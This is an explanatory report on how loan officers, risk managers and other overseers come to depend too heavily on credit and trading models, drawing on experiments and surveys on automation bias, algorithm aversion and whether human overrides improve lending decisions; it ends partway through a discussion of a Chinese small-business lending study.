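# Over-dependence on financial models: deferring overseers, early signs of deterioration, and ways to keep human judgment effective

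## What does it mean to depend too much on a financial model?

A financial model is a quantitative method for turning data into an estimate that informs a decision. Lenders use models to estimate the chance that a borrower will stop paying, which helps them decide whom to lend to and at what price. Insurers use them to price policies, and investment firms use them to limit how much a trader can put at risk. American lenders began buying statistical credit scores in the late 1950s, and large banks adopted daily models of trading losses in the 1990s. Many newer models use machine learning, in which software derives the relation between data and outcomes from past cases instead of following a formula that an analyst chose.

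Firms also employ overseers to check the models, including loan officers, risk managers, trading supervisors and the validators who independently test whether a model is sound. Problems start when a model becomes less accurate in use and the overseers keep accepting its outputs, because the resulting losses can take months to appear in the accounts.

### One loan, from data to decision

Suppose someone applies to borrow £10,000 over three years. The lender collects the application form (income, rent, job), a credit bureau's file on past borrowing and missed payments, and perhaps the applicant's own account history. The lender's model uses these to estimate a probability of default (PD), which is the chance that the borrower will fall seriously behind on payments (commonly by 90 days) within a set period (commonly 12 months).

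The classic method, logistic regression, multiplies each item of data by a weight and adds the results to get a number z. The PD is then 1/(1 + e^−z). Many lenders convert the PD to a score, where higher means safer. A typical scale might set 600 points at odds of 30 good borrowers to 1 bad and add 20 points each time the odds double. On that scale, a PD of 3% is about 602 points and a PD of 6% is about 581.

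The lender also uses the PD to price the loan. If it would lose 60% of the balance in a default, its expected loss is 0.03 × 0.60 × £10,000, or £180, and the interest has to cover that. If the true risk is 6%, the expected loss is £360, so the lender has undercharged by £180, and nothing in the file looks wrong.

A rule turns the estimate into a decision. Say the lender approves below 4%, declines above 8%, and refers everything in between to a loan officer. At 3%, this applicant gets the money without anyone looking. A person could still have stepped in at several points:

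- An analyst can compare the stated income with payslips before the model runs.
- A loan officer decides the referred cases.
- An officer with the authority can override the model, which means changing, ignoring or reversing its output.
- A declined applicant can ask for a person to look again.

A lender must wait 12 months to check a 12-month probability of default (PD) against what happened. This gap between prediction and result is the outcome delay. Even then, one loan's result is weak evidence of whether the estimate was accurate, since 3 in every 100 loans with a 3% risk are expected to default. The lender gets no repayment records from applicants it declines.

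### One trading limit, from model to trade

Banks commonly limit a trading desk's value-at-risk, the loss that its holdings should exceed on only a small share of days, say 1 in 100. The simplest version assumes that daily price changes follow a bell curve. Value-at-risk is then 2.33 × daily volatility (the typical size of a day's price move) × the value of the holdings. A desk with £200 million of shares and a volatility of 1% has a value-at-risk of £4.66 million. Under a limit of £5 million, it can keep those shares and buy a little more. If the volatility estimate rises to 1.5%, the same shares have a value-at-risk of £6.99 million, and the trader has to reduce the holdings to about £143 million or ask for an exception.

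A committee sets the £5 million limit. The trader picks trades that fit under it, a trading supervisor grants or refuses temporary excesses, and a risk manager compares each day's actual profit or loss with the estimate. The outcome is known after a day rather than a year, but the failure is similar to the one in the loan example. If true volatility is 1.5% and the model still uses 1% from a calmer period, the daily report shows £4.66 million, which is under the limit, so nobody gets an alert.

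### Who is checking what

The phrase "human in the loop" covers many roles, according to *Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025), which studied consumer lending through desk research, roundtables and expert interviews. *Crediting Humans* starts from nine roles listed by the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, including correcting the system's recommendation and being accountable for it, and adds a tenth, handling special cases. For over-dependence, the useful distinction between overseers is what each one gets to see.

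A person who approves each case sees every file, usually with the model's recommendation attached. This makes it easy to catch a mistyped income but hard to notice that a whole group of borrowers has become riskier, because if their default rate doubles from 3% to 6%, 94 in 100 still repay. The approval may also become a formality. Züger and colleagues cite the European Court of Justice's ruling on Schufa, the German credit bureau. On their reading, a decision still counts as automated in law if the person making it "draws strongly" on the system's output.

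The person who handles exceptions sees only the cases that the rules refer, which in the loan example are applicants with a PD between 4% and 8%. That person never sees a risky applicant whom the model wrongly places at 3%. So the model's errors help determine which cases its checker sees, and some of the worst errors stay hidden.

An overseer who watches totals follows approval rates, average scores and defaults by month, and may never open a file. This overseer is the only one of the three well placed to see a general shift, but sees it late, because today's 12-month default rate covers loans that the firm made a year or more ago.

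### Two ways to depend too much

Over-dependence means relying on a model more than its current accuracy justifies, or having no workable way to decide without it. Either problem can occur without the other.

Misplaced trust is an error of judgment in which overseers follow a model's output even though they have the skill and authority to disagree and evidence that they should. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output despite evidence against it. The test for misplaced trust is whether people accept the model's output less often when its accuracy falls.

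An organization can depend too much on a model without trusting it too much, if it has lost the means to decide without it. A lender's managers might know that their model has gone wrong, but they let the experienced underwriters go years ago, the application system has no manual route, and the vendor that owns the model will not open it up. They keep using it because 4,000 applications arrive on Monday and they have no other way to process them. The lender can test for this kind of dependence by switching the model off for a day and checking whether loans still go out on defensible terms. Züger and colleagues list both automation bias and "the progressive fading of skills" among the risks of joint human and machine decisions. The first can lead to the second, since people who never disagree with a model get little practice at deciding without it.

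Heavy reliance on an accurate model is not a fault. If a model gets 2 decisions in 100 wrong and a reviewer reverses 10 in 100 more or less at random, the reversals will on average fix 0.2 errors and spoil 9.8 correct decisions, raising the number of wrong decisions from 2 to 11.6. Rejecting a model that is more accurate than one's own judgment is called algorithm aversion, and it can do as much harm as deference, particularly since models have outperformed human underwriters in some lending tests.

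Surveys sometimes count under-reliance and over-reliance together. *Study*, a press release from the software company SAS about research by the analyst firm IDC, puts 47% of banks in a "trust dilemma", meaning that they either underuse reliable AI or rely on AI that nobody has adequately validated. Those two groups need opposite advice, so the combined figure is not much use for judging over-dependence.

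### Why the agreement rate proves so little

Reviewers can agree with a model as often as before while missing more of its errors, so counting how often they agree can fail as a check on their work. Suppose reviewers look at 100 cases, the model is wrong in 2, and they override 2. Agreement is 98%. Later the model weakens and is wrong in 6 cases of 100, while the reviewers still override 2. Agreement is still 98%, but at least 4 errors now get through.

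"At least" matters, because the overrides may not have landed on the errors. Each override of a correct output adds a new mistake.

| | Model errors per 100 | Overrides | Agreement rate | Wrong decisions if both overrides hit errors | Wrong decisions if neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 | 2 | 98% | 0 | 4 |
| After | 6 | 2 | 98% | 4 | 8 |

With N cases and O overrides, the agreement rate is 1 − O/N. This formula does not include E, the number of model errors. If h of the overrides are of model errors, the other E − h errors pass, and h cannot exceed O. The same agreement rate can therefore occur with excellent oversight, useless oversight, or oversight that has deteriorated over the past year. A rising override rate does not prove that oversight is effective either, since the extra overrides may be replacing good decisions with bad ones.

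An institution needs to know h/E, the share of errors that reviewers catch, and h/O, the share of overrides that were right. Calculating either requires knowing which outputs were wrong. In lending, the institution learns this only after the outcome delay, if at all, unless it has planted known mistakes among the cases. The example is also simpler than real lending because it treats each output as plainly right or wrong. A PD of 3% is neither right nor wrong for any single borrower, and its error can be seen only across a group.

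### How much firms delegate now

The newest official figures come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey that the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published on 26 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 86% of the 196 firms that responded use AI. Of the 105 that completed the full questionnaire, 80% have deployed AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks with some independence.

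Most of that 80% does not involve much delegation. The most common agents help with office productivity and coding. 80% of the firms reported having agents that support decisions, 46% agents that act within predefined rules, 22% agents that need a person's approval for certain actions, and only 2% agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, or plan to within a year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that draws on a Financial Times report.

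These answers are about agents, though, and a credit scorecard with an automatic cut-off is not usually one. A lender could approve thousands of loans a week without human review and still be among the 91%. The previous edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), came closer to measuring this older kind of delegation. The 118 firms in it reported that 55% of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making and that 2% were fully autonomous. That 2% is a share of uses, so it can't be compared directly with the 2% of firms in 2026.

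A second October 2026 survey is more dramatic. FT Longitude, the research arm of the Financial Times, questioned 300 banking leaders in 31 countries. SAS and Microsoft commissioned the survey (Noto, 2026, *Banks Embrace AI but Lag on Governance*). SAS sells risk and compliance software and Microsoft sells AI, so both gain if banks conclude they should adopt more AI and buy better controls for it. The answers may still be accurate, but the sponsors had an interest in which questions were asked.

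*Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 299 of the 300 banks use AI in credit and risk decisions. That figure counts any use, from a background summary to an automatic refusal, so it doesn't show who has the final say. Only 18% have fully operational governance processes for AI, and 19% monitor in real time for drift, a change in a model's data or in how those data relate to outcomes. A monthly check may well be enough for a 12-month loan model, so the low rate of real-time monitoring matters less there than in trading or fraud detection.

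In the same survey, 76% of the leaders expect AI to make risk and credit decisions autonomously at scale by 2031, and Noto puts the share who expect it within two years at about 25%. These forecasts are opinions from people under competitive pressure to sound prepared. The UK answers about agents, which cover plans for the coming year, are much more cautious.

The rise in models built by outside suppliers is better evidence of growing dependence. Outside suppliers provide 53% of the AI systems that UK firms rate as highly material, up from 35% in 2024, according to the Bank of England and FCA survey reported in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026). About 77% of respondents claim deep knowledge of the AI they developed themselves, but 24% claim it for third-party systems, and 81% rely on the vendor's assurances and contract terms for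 those systems. A firm in that position will find it hard to tell whether its trust in a system is still justified. In the FT Longitude survey, 42% of banks also had no defined "kill switch" for shutting off a model that crosses preset boundaries. These figures don't show how many firms could still decide loan applications by hand if they had to.

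## Do the people who oversee models defer to them, and why?

People who oversee models often defer to them, but there is little direct evidence from finance, and some of it shows overseers changing a model's output quite freely. Surveys of how much firms delegate to models don't show what a loan officer does when the model is wrong. That requires an experiment or access to a bank's files, and researchers have run most of the experiments in aviation, the courts and hiring.

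### Following a wrong answer, and missing a silent one

Automation bias covers two errors. A commission error is following a wrong output. For example, a loan officer might approve an applicant to whom the model gives a 3% chance of default, even though the payslip in the file shows a third of the income the model used. An omission error is missing a problem because the system raised no alert, as could happen with the trading limit described earlier, where the model used an out-of-date volatility. Some researchers use "automation bias" only for the first error and call the second "automation complacency".

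A loan officer who approves every case with a recommendation attached is more likely to make commission errors, while anyone who waits for the model to refer or flag something is more likely to make omission errors. Omission errors are also harder to investigate afterwards, because there may be no ignored evidence, such as a payslip, to point to.

Psychologists first studied both errors in aviation. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task. Some students had an automated aid that was reliable but imperfect. They missed events that the aid failed to announce, and they followed its wrong prompts even when their other instruments contradicted it. Students without the aid did better on those events.

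Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research available by 2010 and identified three reasons people defer to automated systems, summarized in Gsenger and Strle's *Trust, Automation Bias and Aversion* (2021). People save effort by using simple rules, assume the system has more analytical power than they do, and pass responsibility to it, much as team members do less when others share the work. Complacency was worst with highly reliable systems, particularly under heavy workloads, and it affected experts as well as novices. Systems that recommended a specific action produced more bias than systems that only helped with the analysis. On that evidence, a screen showing "approve" is riskier than one showing a probability of default and the figures behind it.

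In 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people online to predict the behavior of criminal defendants and loan applicants with the help of an algorithm's estimate. The participants could not judge the algorithm's accuracy or their own, and they did not rely on the algorithm more when it performed better. This pattern would be worrying at a lender, because people who don't notice good performance are unlikely to notice when it declines. In 2021, Gsenger and Strle still found research on such attitudes in credit scoring "scarce".

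### What newer experiments add

One of the most careful recent tests comes from the courts, and finance has no published equivalent. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, studied debt-collection cases in Los Angeles where the debtor never responded. A reviewer has to check that the documents meet a list of legal requirements, which is similar to checking a loan file. The team trained 66 law students for 80 minutes, randomly assigned them to work with or without an AI assistant, and gave each student 12 cases with a limit of 10 minutes per case.

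Students with the AI assistant were 25.9% faster and, on average across the seven requirements, 5.3 percentage points more accurate. They accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes. The assistant was more accurate than the unaided students on every requirement, so following it was usually right.

The design probably helped, because each recommendation came with quotations from the case papers, highlighted on the original page, so a student could verify it in seconds. An explanation that only makes a recommendation sound reasonable may have the opposite effect. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports on research in which 228 experienced evaluators of innovation proposals made worse decisions with an AI that explained its reasoning than with one that only gave a recommendation. Lenders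 who add explanations to a model's output should therefore ask whether loan officers can check them.

Worledge and colleagues also looked at how the court had handled such cases without the assistant. In a random sample of 92 requests for judgment, the court had rejected none on the requirements the researchers audited, although 6 had defects that should have prevented judgment. Court attorneys spend about four minutes on a case. Some apparent deference to machines may be how hurried people treat any file that looks complete.

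In lending, ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically. That suggests they had been accepting the recommendations too readily, at least at that lender. Other field studies examine whether overrides help in general. Crosman's *Another potential AI problem* (2026), in the trade newspaper American Banker, reports that bankers have started to worry about the problem too, but their worry doesn't show how common it is.

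### Nine years of ratings at one bank

*Managers Versus Machines* (Harding and Vasconcelos, 2022) uses data from a large American commercial bank on 37,449 credit ratings of 4,414 business borrowers, made between 2010 and 2018. For each rating, a scorecard first placed the borrower on a scale from 1 (very safe) to 15 (very risky). A manager then set the final rating, using the borrower's accounts and softer information, such as how its management had handled past trouble.

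These managers often overrode the scorecard. In totals calculated from the paper's table of scorecard and final ratings, they kept the scorecard's rating in 55% of cases, judged the borrower riskier in 28% and judged it safer in 17%. Most of the changes were in the middle of the scale.

To see whether managers used less discretion over time, Harding and Vasconcelos trained a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, to predict managers' final ratings from the scorecard rating and the rest of the file. They did this separately for each year, with about 4,160 ratings in each. The forest predicted 91.2% of final ratings correctly in 2010 and 96.4% in 2018, and they concluded that managers seemed to be becoming "more algorithmic".

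They suggest that the bank may have improved its scorecard, so that managers had less to correct, or that managers may have come to rely on the scorecard more, whatever its quality. A better scorecard would be good news, but the increased reliance could be a step towards over-dependence.

The data can't separate the two, because that requires knowing whether the scorecard became more accurate. Comparing its ratings with defaults in each year would test this, but there were only 359 defaults in nine years, about 40 a year across the whole rating scale. The bank also renegotiated many loans individually, so defaults were a poor record of which borrowers had got into trouble. Harding and Vasconcelos left defaults out of the analysis and took the scorecard as given.

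Managers can also be predictable without deferring to the scorecard. A manager who always adds one notch for restaurants is perfectly predictable but overrides the scorecard on every restaurant. The forest's accuracy rose even without access to the scorecard rating, from 89.5% to 95.8%, a slightly larger gain than when it had the rating. A third explanation therefore also fits, which is that managers became more consistent with one another, perhaps because the bank tightened its rules. A yearly count of overrides would have helped, but the paper doesn't include one. Even a falling count would be ambiguous, for the same reason that the agreement rate is.

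### Wanting the score but not the reasons

Overseers can also defer by choosing not to learn how a model reached its answer. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) tested this with real $10,000 loans from a private American lender. Participants acted as loan officers and considered two unemployed borrowers, one rated low risk by an AI and the other high risk. They could follow the AI and approve one loan, or override it and approve both (*Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, Chan's public registration of the design, 2025).

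Chan randomly assigned participants to one of two bonus schemes, which Altiorem's summary of the study, *Preference for explainable AI*, describes as either a flat $0.50 or $1.00 only if the loan was repaid. About 80% of participants chose to see the AI's prediction, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation when they had the option, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely to look at the prediction and less likely to look at the explanation. The institute reports that they were about 10 percentage points more likely to avoid explanations in a condition that drew attention to fairness, while Altiorem reports 8.8 points.

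The explanation could reveal that the AI had marked a borrower down for race or sex. Participants who learned this were more likely to override the AI, which could cost them their bonus. Participants who skipped the explanation could take the profitable option without thinking about discrimination. When Chan replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones, the gap almost disappeared.

People in the experiment avoided reasons that would have made the profitable choice uncomfortable. The experiment gave no sign that a bonus would also make them avoid learning about other problems, such as a model using out-of-date incomes. The participants were also recruited online and had only a dollar at stake. A real loan officer has more to gain from a bonus and more to lose from a discrimination case, and it is hard to say which would have more influence.

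Chan's second experiment is more relevant to everyday checking. An AI labeled a loan high risk, possibly because the borrower had a two-year gap in employment. Participants stated how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. They then received, for free, private information that the borrower had spent those two years earning a professional certificate. This should have made the explanation more valuable, because participants now knew that the label was unreliable if it was based on the gap. Instead, the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose (by 23.7%) only when someone explained the logic to them.

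Human reviewers are supposed to be useful because they have information the model lacks. These participants had such information but didn't realize they needed to ask what the model had used.

### When does it pay to check?

Not every unchecked case is a lapse. If a model is rarely wrong, a reviewer who investigates every file wastes most of the effort. Checking a case is worth it when

e × d × L > c

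where e is the model's error rate, d is the chance that the reviewer spots an error if there is one, L is the loss from an error that gets through, and c is the cost of the check.

Suppose a reviewer spots half of all errors, an error costs $5,000 and a check costs $40. If the model is wrong in 2% of cases, a check saves 0.02 × 0.5 × $5,000, or $50 on average, which is more than it costs. At an error rate of 1%, it saves only $25. The break-even rate is $40 / (0.5 × $5,000), or 1.6%. A reviewer who correctly believes that the rate is 1% is therefore right not to check the files.

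Now suppose the model deteriorates and the error rate rises to 5%. A check is now worth $125, so the lender loses an average of $85 on each file that goes unchecked. But the reviewer still believes the rate is 1% and doesn't check. By not checking, the reviewer also gives up the quickest way to find out that the rate has risen. In 200 checked files, the reviewer would expect to spot 1 error at the old rate and 5 at the new one. Without checks, the reviewer has to wait for the defaults, which may take a year.

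The other terms also depend on people's beliefs. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier work in which reliance depends on how accurate people think the model is, how accurate they think they are, and what they expect to gain or lose. A reviewer who has lost skill through lack of practice has less reason to check. If d falls from 50% to 20%, the break-even error rate rises from 1.6% to 4%.

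Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, uses similar reasoning to show that a more accurate AI can lead to worse final decisions. In his model, a reviewer either checks the case, which takes effort but always gives the right answer, or goes with the AI. The reviewer skips the check when the AI's signal makes the answer look certain enough. A better AI makes more answers look certain, so the reviewer skips more checks, and some of the unchecked answers are wrong.

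The table shows the results of his formulas when half the candidates are suitable and a check costs a tenth of what a correct decision is worth.

| Accuracy of the AI alone | Cases the reviewer doesn't check | Final decisions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no better than chance) | 0% | 0% |
| 75% | 20% | 1.0% |
| 85% | 51% | 1.6% |
| 97% | 90% | 0.7% |

Errors rise and then fall as the AI improves. The 85% AI leads to more mistakes than the 75% one, but it is still the better deal for the firm to buy unless mistakes harm someone the calculation leaves out, such as the borrower. If a correct decision is worth $100, the combined cost of errors and checking is about $9.00 a case with the 75% AI and $6.50 with the 85% one, because the reviewer does much less checking.

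### Recruiters with a better and a worse AI

Dell'Acqua then tested the prediction in hiring; finance has no equivalent experiment. He hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each on mathematical ability alone. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that includes a maths test, so he knew which judgments were right. The recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus up to $20 for accuracy.

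He randomly gave each of them a perfect AI, one that was right about 85% of the time, one right about 75% of the time, or no AI, and told them how accurate theirs was. They judged 4 applications alone and 8 with the AI, with feedback after each of these, then 32 more without feedback. Only the last 32 counted.

Recruiters followed the 85% AI more often than the 75% one and spent less time on each application. Those with the 75% AI were also more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant when decisions were scored as right or wrong. It was significant only on a 10-point scale that combines the decision with the recruiter's stated confidence, so part of the gap may reflect how sure people felt. More experienced recruiters accounted for most of the 75% group's advantage.

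A later account also overstates the study's result. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* as saying that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with lower-quality AI "or no AI at all". But Dell’Acqua found that recruiters did better with either imperfect AI than with none.

The most useful result for a lender may be that recruiters relied on their AI less and worked harder when told it was right 75% of the time instead of 85%. But nobody tells a loan officer when a model's accuracy drops. Dell'Acqua held each AI's accuracy fixed, as did Worledge and colleagues, so neither experiment tests whether reviewers notice a model getting worse.

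### Blame, queues and targets

The checking rule above assumes that the reviewer bears the lender's loss, which is rarely true. A loan officer who follows the model and approves a bad loan can cite its recommendation, but one who wrongly overrides the model has to explain a personal decision.

Suppose the officer expects four times as much blame for a wrong override as for following a wrong output. If p is the chance that the model is wrong in this case, overriding carries less expected blame only when p is greater than 4(1 − p), which means p must be above 80%. An officer who is 70% sure that the model is wrong will still follow it, which is sensible given how the lender assigns blame.

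Some evidence from outside finance suggests that overseers do defer to models. Gsenger and Strle cite work on police officers who follow the patrol route an algorithm suggests because they would otherwise have to justify departing from it. They also cite research on child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania who moved their own risk estimates towards the model's, although they were free to disagree. If a lender requires written reasons when a loan officer overrides a model but not when the officer agrees with it, agreeing becomes the easier option, even though the requirement seems like good record-keeping.

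A heavy workload raises the cost of a check, because 20 minutes a loan officer spends on one file is 20 minutes taken from the next. If this raises the cost from $40 to $80, the break-even error rate doubles to 3.2%, and an officer who would have investigated at a 2% error rate now lets the file through. Gsenger and Strle report that complacency may partly be a way of coping with a high workload. The law students' good results may therefore not apply to court staff, who have about four minutes a case, while the students had up to 10.

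The effect of a target depends on what it rewards. The bank that Harding and Vasconcelos studied judged the loan officers who found new business on the number of deals, and the managers who set the ratings on the risk they took on. The managers raised risk ratings far more often than they lowered them, as such a target would encourage. If the bank had judged them on files cleared per day, they would probably have made fewer changes of either kind.

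Colleagues also influence whether people defer to a model. Gsenger and Strle describe an experiment in which people could pay $2 for an algorithm's help with a maze that was worth $5 if they solved it within a minute. Some learned that the algorithm was 75% accurate, and others learned what share of people had used it. Its popularity persuaded people more than anything else did. A new loan officer whose colleagues all accept a model's output may take that as evidence that the model is good.

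Employers control many of these causes. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that automation bias is the only psychological bias that the European Union's AI law mentions by name. The law requires the companies that supply high-risk systems to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. But suppliers don't set loan officers' caseloads or decide who takes the blame, and an officer with 40 files to clear by evening may not have time to question the model, even if fully aware of automation bias.

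### When people reject a model that is right

People also show algorithm aversion. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to choose between an algorithm's forecasts and a human's, often their own. Participants forgave human errors more easily than the algorithm's, and those who had watched the algorithm make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the human.

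In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm instead of a person. Their paper, *Algorithm Appreciation*, is more compatible with the earlier *Algorithm Aversion* than the titles suggest, because its participants mostly weren't shown how the advice had performed, while the aversion in the earlier work appeared after people saw the algorithm err. Logg's team also found that the preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm and their own judgment, and that experienced forecasters discounted the algorithm's advice, which made them less accurate.

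Bank staff can be just as reluctant to follow a model. Harding and Vasconcelos cite a 2020 study in which Selina Carter and Jonathan Hersh gave managers at a large bank an algorithm's predictions of loan performance. Most of the managers did not change their beliefs. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, the more experienced recruiters did better than the novices with the AI that was 75% accurate but worse with the 85% accurate and perfect ones, probably because they were more willing to depart from the advice.

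Dell'Acqua's theory assumes that a check always gives the right answer, so a reviewer who underrates the AI, and therefore checks more, makes better decisions. He points out that aversion to the AI looks harmless because of this assumption, which does not hold for a loan officer's checks.

The evidence suggests that people are more likely to defer to a model when it is usually right, its mistakes are slow to appear, their workload is heavy, and disagreeing takes effort or could get them blamed. They are more likely to reject it when they have recently seen it fail, have long experience of their own, or think the task calls for human judgment. In one experiment that Gsenger and Strle describe, people trusted algorithms as much as humans with mechanical tasks but less with tasks such as scheduling staff.

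By that reasoning, deference should be more common in consumer lending. Loan officers handle many files, most borrowers repay however accurate the model is, and a bad estimate takes a year to show. Aversion should be more common in trading, because traders see a model's errors the next morning and are confident in their own views. No experiment has compared the two settings directly. The same staff could also switch from one error to the other. Loan officers who have accepted a model's outputs with little scrutiny for years may stop trusting it after one well-publicized failure, even where it still works.

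## Do human overrides make a model's decisions better or worse?

Human overrides can make a model's decisions better or worse. In lending, people have improved on a model when they had information it lacked or could see that its reasons were inconsistent. They have made its decisions worse when they disagreed with it often, had nothing to add, or stood to gain from a particular answer.

A direct test would randomly assign loan applications either to a model deciding alone or to a model whose decisions a person can override. Few lenders have allowed such a test, so much of the evidence comes from comparisons that only approximate it.

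### Underwriters against an automated system

The strongest case against human judgment comes from American car loans. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021), in *Rise of the Machines*, studied a large lender that buys loans from more than 4,000 dealerships. From 2013, the lender randomly assigned each application, with equal odds, to either a human underwriter or an automated system that made the whole decision. About 140,000 of the roughly 2 million applications became loans.

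The underwriters' loans earned a profit of 26.4%, and the system's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more, an improvement of 10.2%. The system's loans also defaulted less often, by 1.6 percentage points on a rate of about 23.5% (many of the borrowers had poor credit), although their interest rates were 0.44 percentage points higher.

After Jansen and colleagues adjusted for differences in borrowers, loan terms, cars and dealers, the default gap widened to 2.1 points and the profit gap shrank only to 2.4. The adjustment matters because only about 7% of applications became loans, so the system might have ended up with safer borrowers.

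Some of the gap came more from incentives than from skill. Lenders bid against each other for these loans, so an underwriter who offers a low rate wins more of them. The lender also required an exception and a higher rate for risky borrowers who borrowed more than 125% of the car's value, and underwriters approved an unusual number of risky loans just below that limit. For loans in that range, the system's default rate after 36 months was 8 points lower than the underwriters', and its profit was 7.5 points higher.

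The published version of *Rise of the Machines* reports that underwriters and the system did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the underwriters' results fell sharply as loans became riskier and more complex, meaning that default was harder to predict. Lenders often reserve difficult cases for people, which would have been a mistake at this lender.

The experiment compared people with the system, though, without letting them correct it. It shows that this lender would have lost money by going back to human underwriting, but not what would have happened if an underwriter had reviewed the system's decisions and changed a few.

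### Giving suppliers a slider

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) came closer to testing overrides. It studied trade credit, in which suppliers deliver goods before customers pay. The suppliers used a platform called Credit2B, whose model scores each customer and recommends a credit limit. In December 2018 the researchers randomly gave half of 428 suppliers a slider for moving the recommended limit up or down, and told them to use it to add their "expertise and private information". The other half got only the recommendation.

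Over the next two months, late payments fell 13% more among suppliers with the slider than among those without it. These suppliers moved credit between customers, making many small cuts and a few large increases, without lending more in total.

The benefit came from private companies with no social media accounts, about which the model presumably had the least data. The slider made no measurable difference for listed companies or for private ones with accounts. It made payment worse among customers with many competing suppliers. The suppliers may have chosen to accept that, because total orders also grew far more in the slider group. A model that predicts only late payment doesn't account for future sales, so some overrides that look like errors by its standard may have been good business.

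This was a mild test of credit judgment, because a payment counted as a default once it was a day late and two months is a short time. Both groups could already depart from the model to some extent, and the amount they lent differed from its recommendation by 62% on average, so the trial compares more discretion with less rather than a person with a model left alone. The researchers also did not register their customer groups in advance, and Costello sat on the platform's advisory board. Still, discretion helped most where the model had little data, as lending theory would predict.

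### A few disagreements, in the right places

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which evaluators judged loan applications with an algorithm's help. In its four conditions, evaluators had either limited or rich information about the applicant and either saw the algorithm's reasons or did not. Joint decisions were better than those made by the evaluators alone or the algorithm alone, by amounts that varied with the conditions.

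Lu told ASU News that the algorithm was already very accurate and that the gains came from a fairly small number of cases in which evaluators corrected a specific mistake. Too much disagreement made decisions worse. The useful overrides tended to follow what the researchers call "self-contradiction", where the factors behind a recommendation don't seem consistent with one another. A made-up example is a recommendation to decline with a long, clean repayment record listed among the main reasons. When evaluators merely differed from the algorithm in general, they disagreed with it more often but got no better results.

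Seeing the algorithm's reasons barely changed how often evaluators disagreed with it, but it made their overrides more accurate. This complicates the earlier suggestion that the loan officers accepted recommendations too readily. They seem to have disagreed about as often as they should have, but on the wrong cases. Most of the improvement came from fewer wrongful rejections, without a significant rise in bad approvals.

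Lu and Yingjie Zhang also ran an experiment with a microlending platform in China, described in the W. P. Carey School of Business' *Better together* (2025). In *1 + 1 > 2?*, they report that evaluators could not improve on the machine's decisions when they had either a large amount of information or the machine's explanations, but not both. Evaluators who had both significantly reduced the default rate compared with machine-only decisions.

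The two papers share two researchers and vary the same two things, so they are not fully independent confirmations. They also seem to conflict with the study of innovation proposals described earlier, in which an AI's explanations led experienced evaluators to worse decisions. One possible reason is that a loan evaluator with a full file can check an explanation against it, while someone with little information can only judge whether the explanation sounds right.

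### Officers who lent more than the AI advised

*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies everyday overrides at a company in Zhejiang, China, that lends to small business owners. An AI recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. A randomly assigned loan officer then meets the applicant online for 30 minutes and makes the final decision. The study analyzes 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024.

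| Average per loan | AI's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |
| Profit | 12,109 yuan (estimated) | 13,153 yuan |

The officers earned about 9% more per loan than the AI, but they did it by lending more. Dividing the average profit by the average credit limit gives roughly 8.1% for the officers and 9.5% for the AI. Although the officers earned more on average, their changes reduced the value of about 43% of the loans.

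The officers' average gain was only 0.21% of the amount lent, and it varied widely. By the paper's estimates, they gained about an extra 0.2% to 0.5% of the loan when their notes recorded soft information, which is hard to put into a database, such as whether the family would support the borrower or why a lawsuit had happened. Conflicts of interest, such as coming from the borrower's home town or having approved fewer loans than colleagues, were associated with a loss of about 0.6% to 1.0%, several times the average gain. Signs of algorithm aversion or fatigue were associated with losses of 0.2% to 1.5%. One officer told the researchers that officers with a decade or more in the job had "better judgement than the model."

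The profit under the AI's recommendation is an estimate, because nobody made those loans. In a discussion of *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Miao Liu objects most strongly to the assumption that a borrower who defaulted on the officer's terms would also have defaulted on the AI's. Suppose the AI recommends 100,000 yuan, the officer lends 200,000, and the borrower can't manage the payments. If the company loses 30% of the balance, it loses 60,000 yuan. The calculation assumes that the smaller loan would also have failed, losing 30,000, so the estimated cost of the officer's override is only 30,000. But if the borrower could have repaid the smaller loan and the company would have earned 10,000 on it, the override cost the company 70,000.

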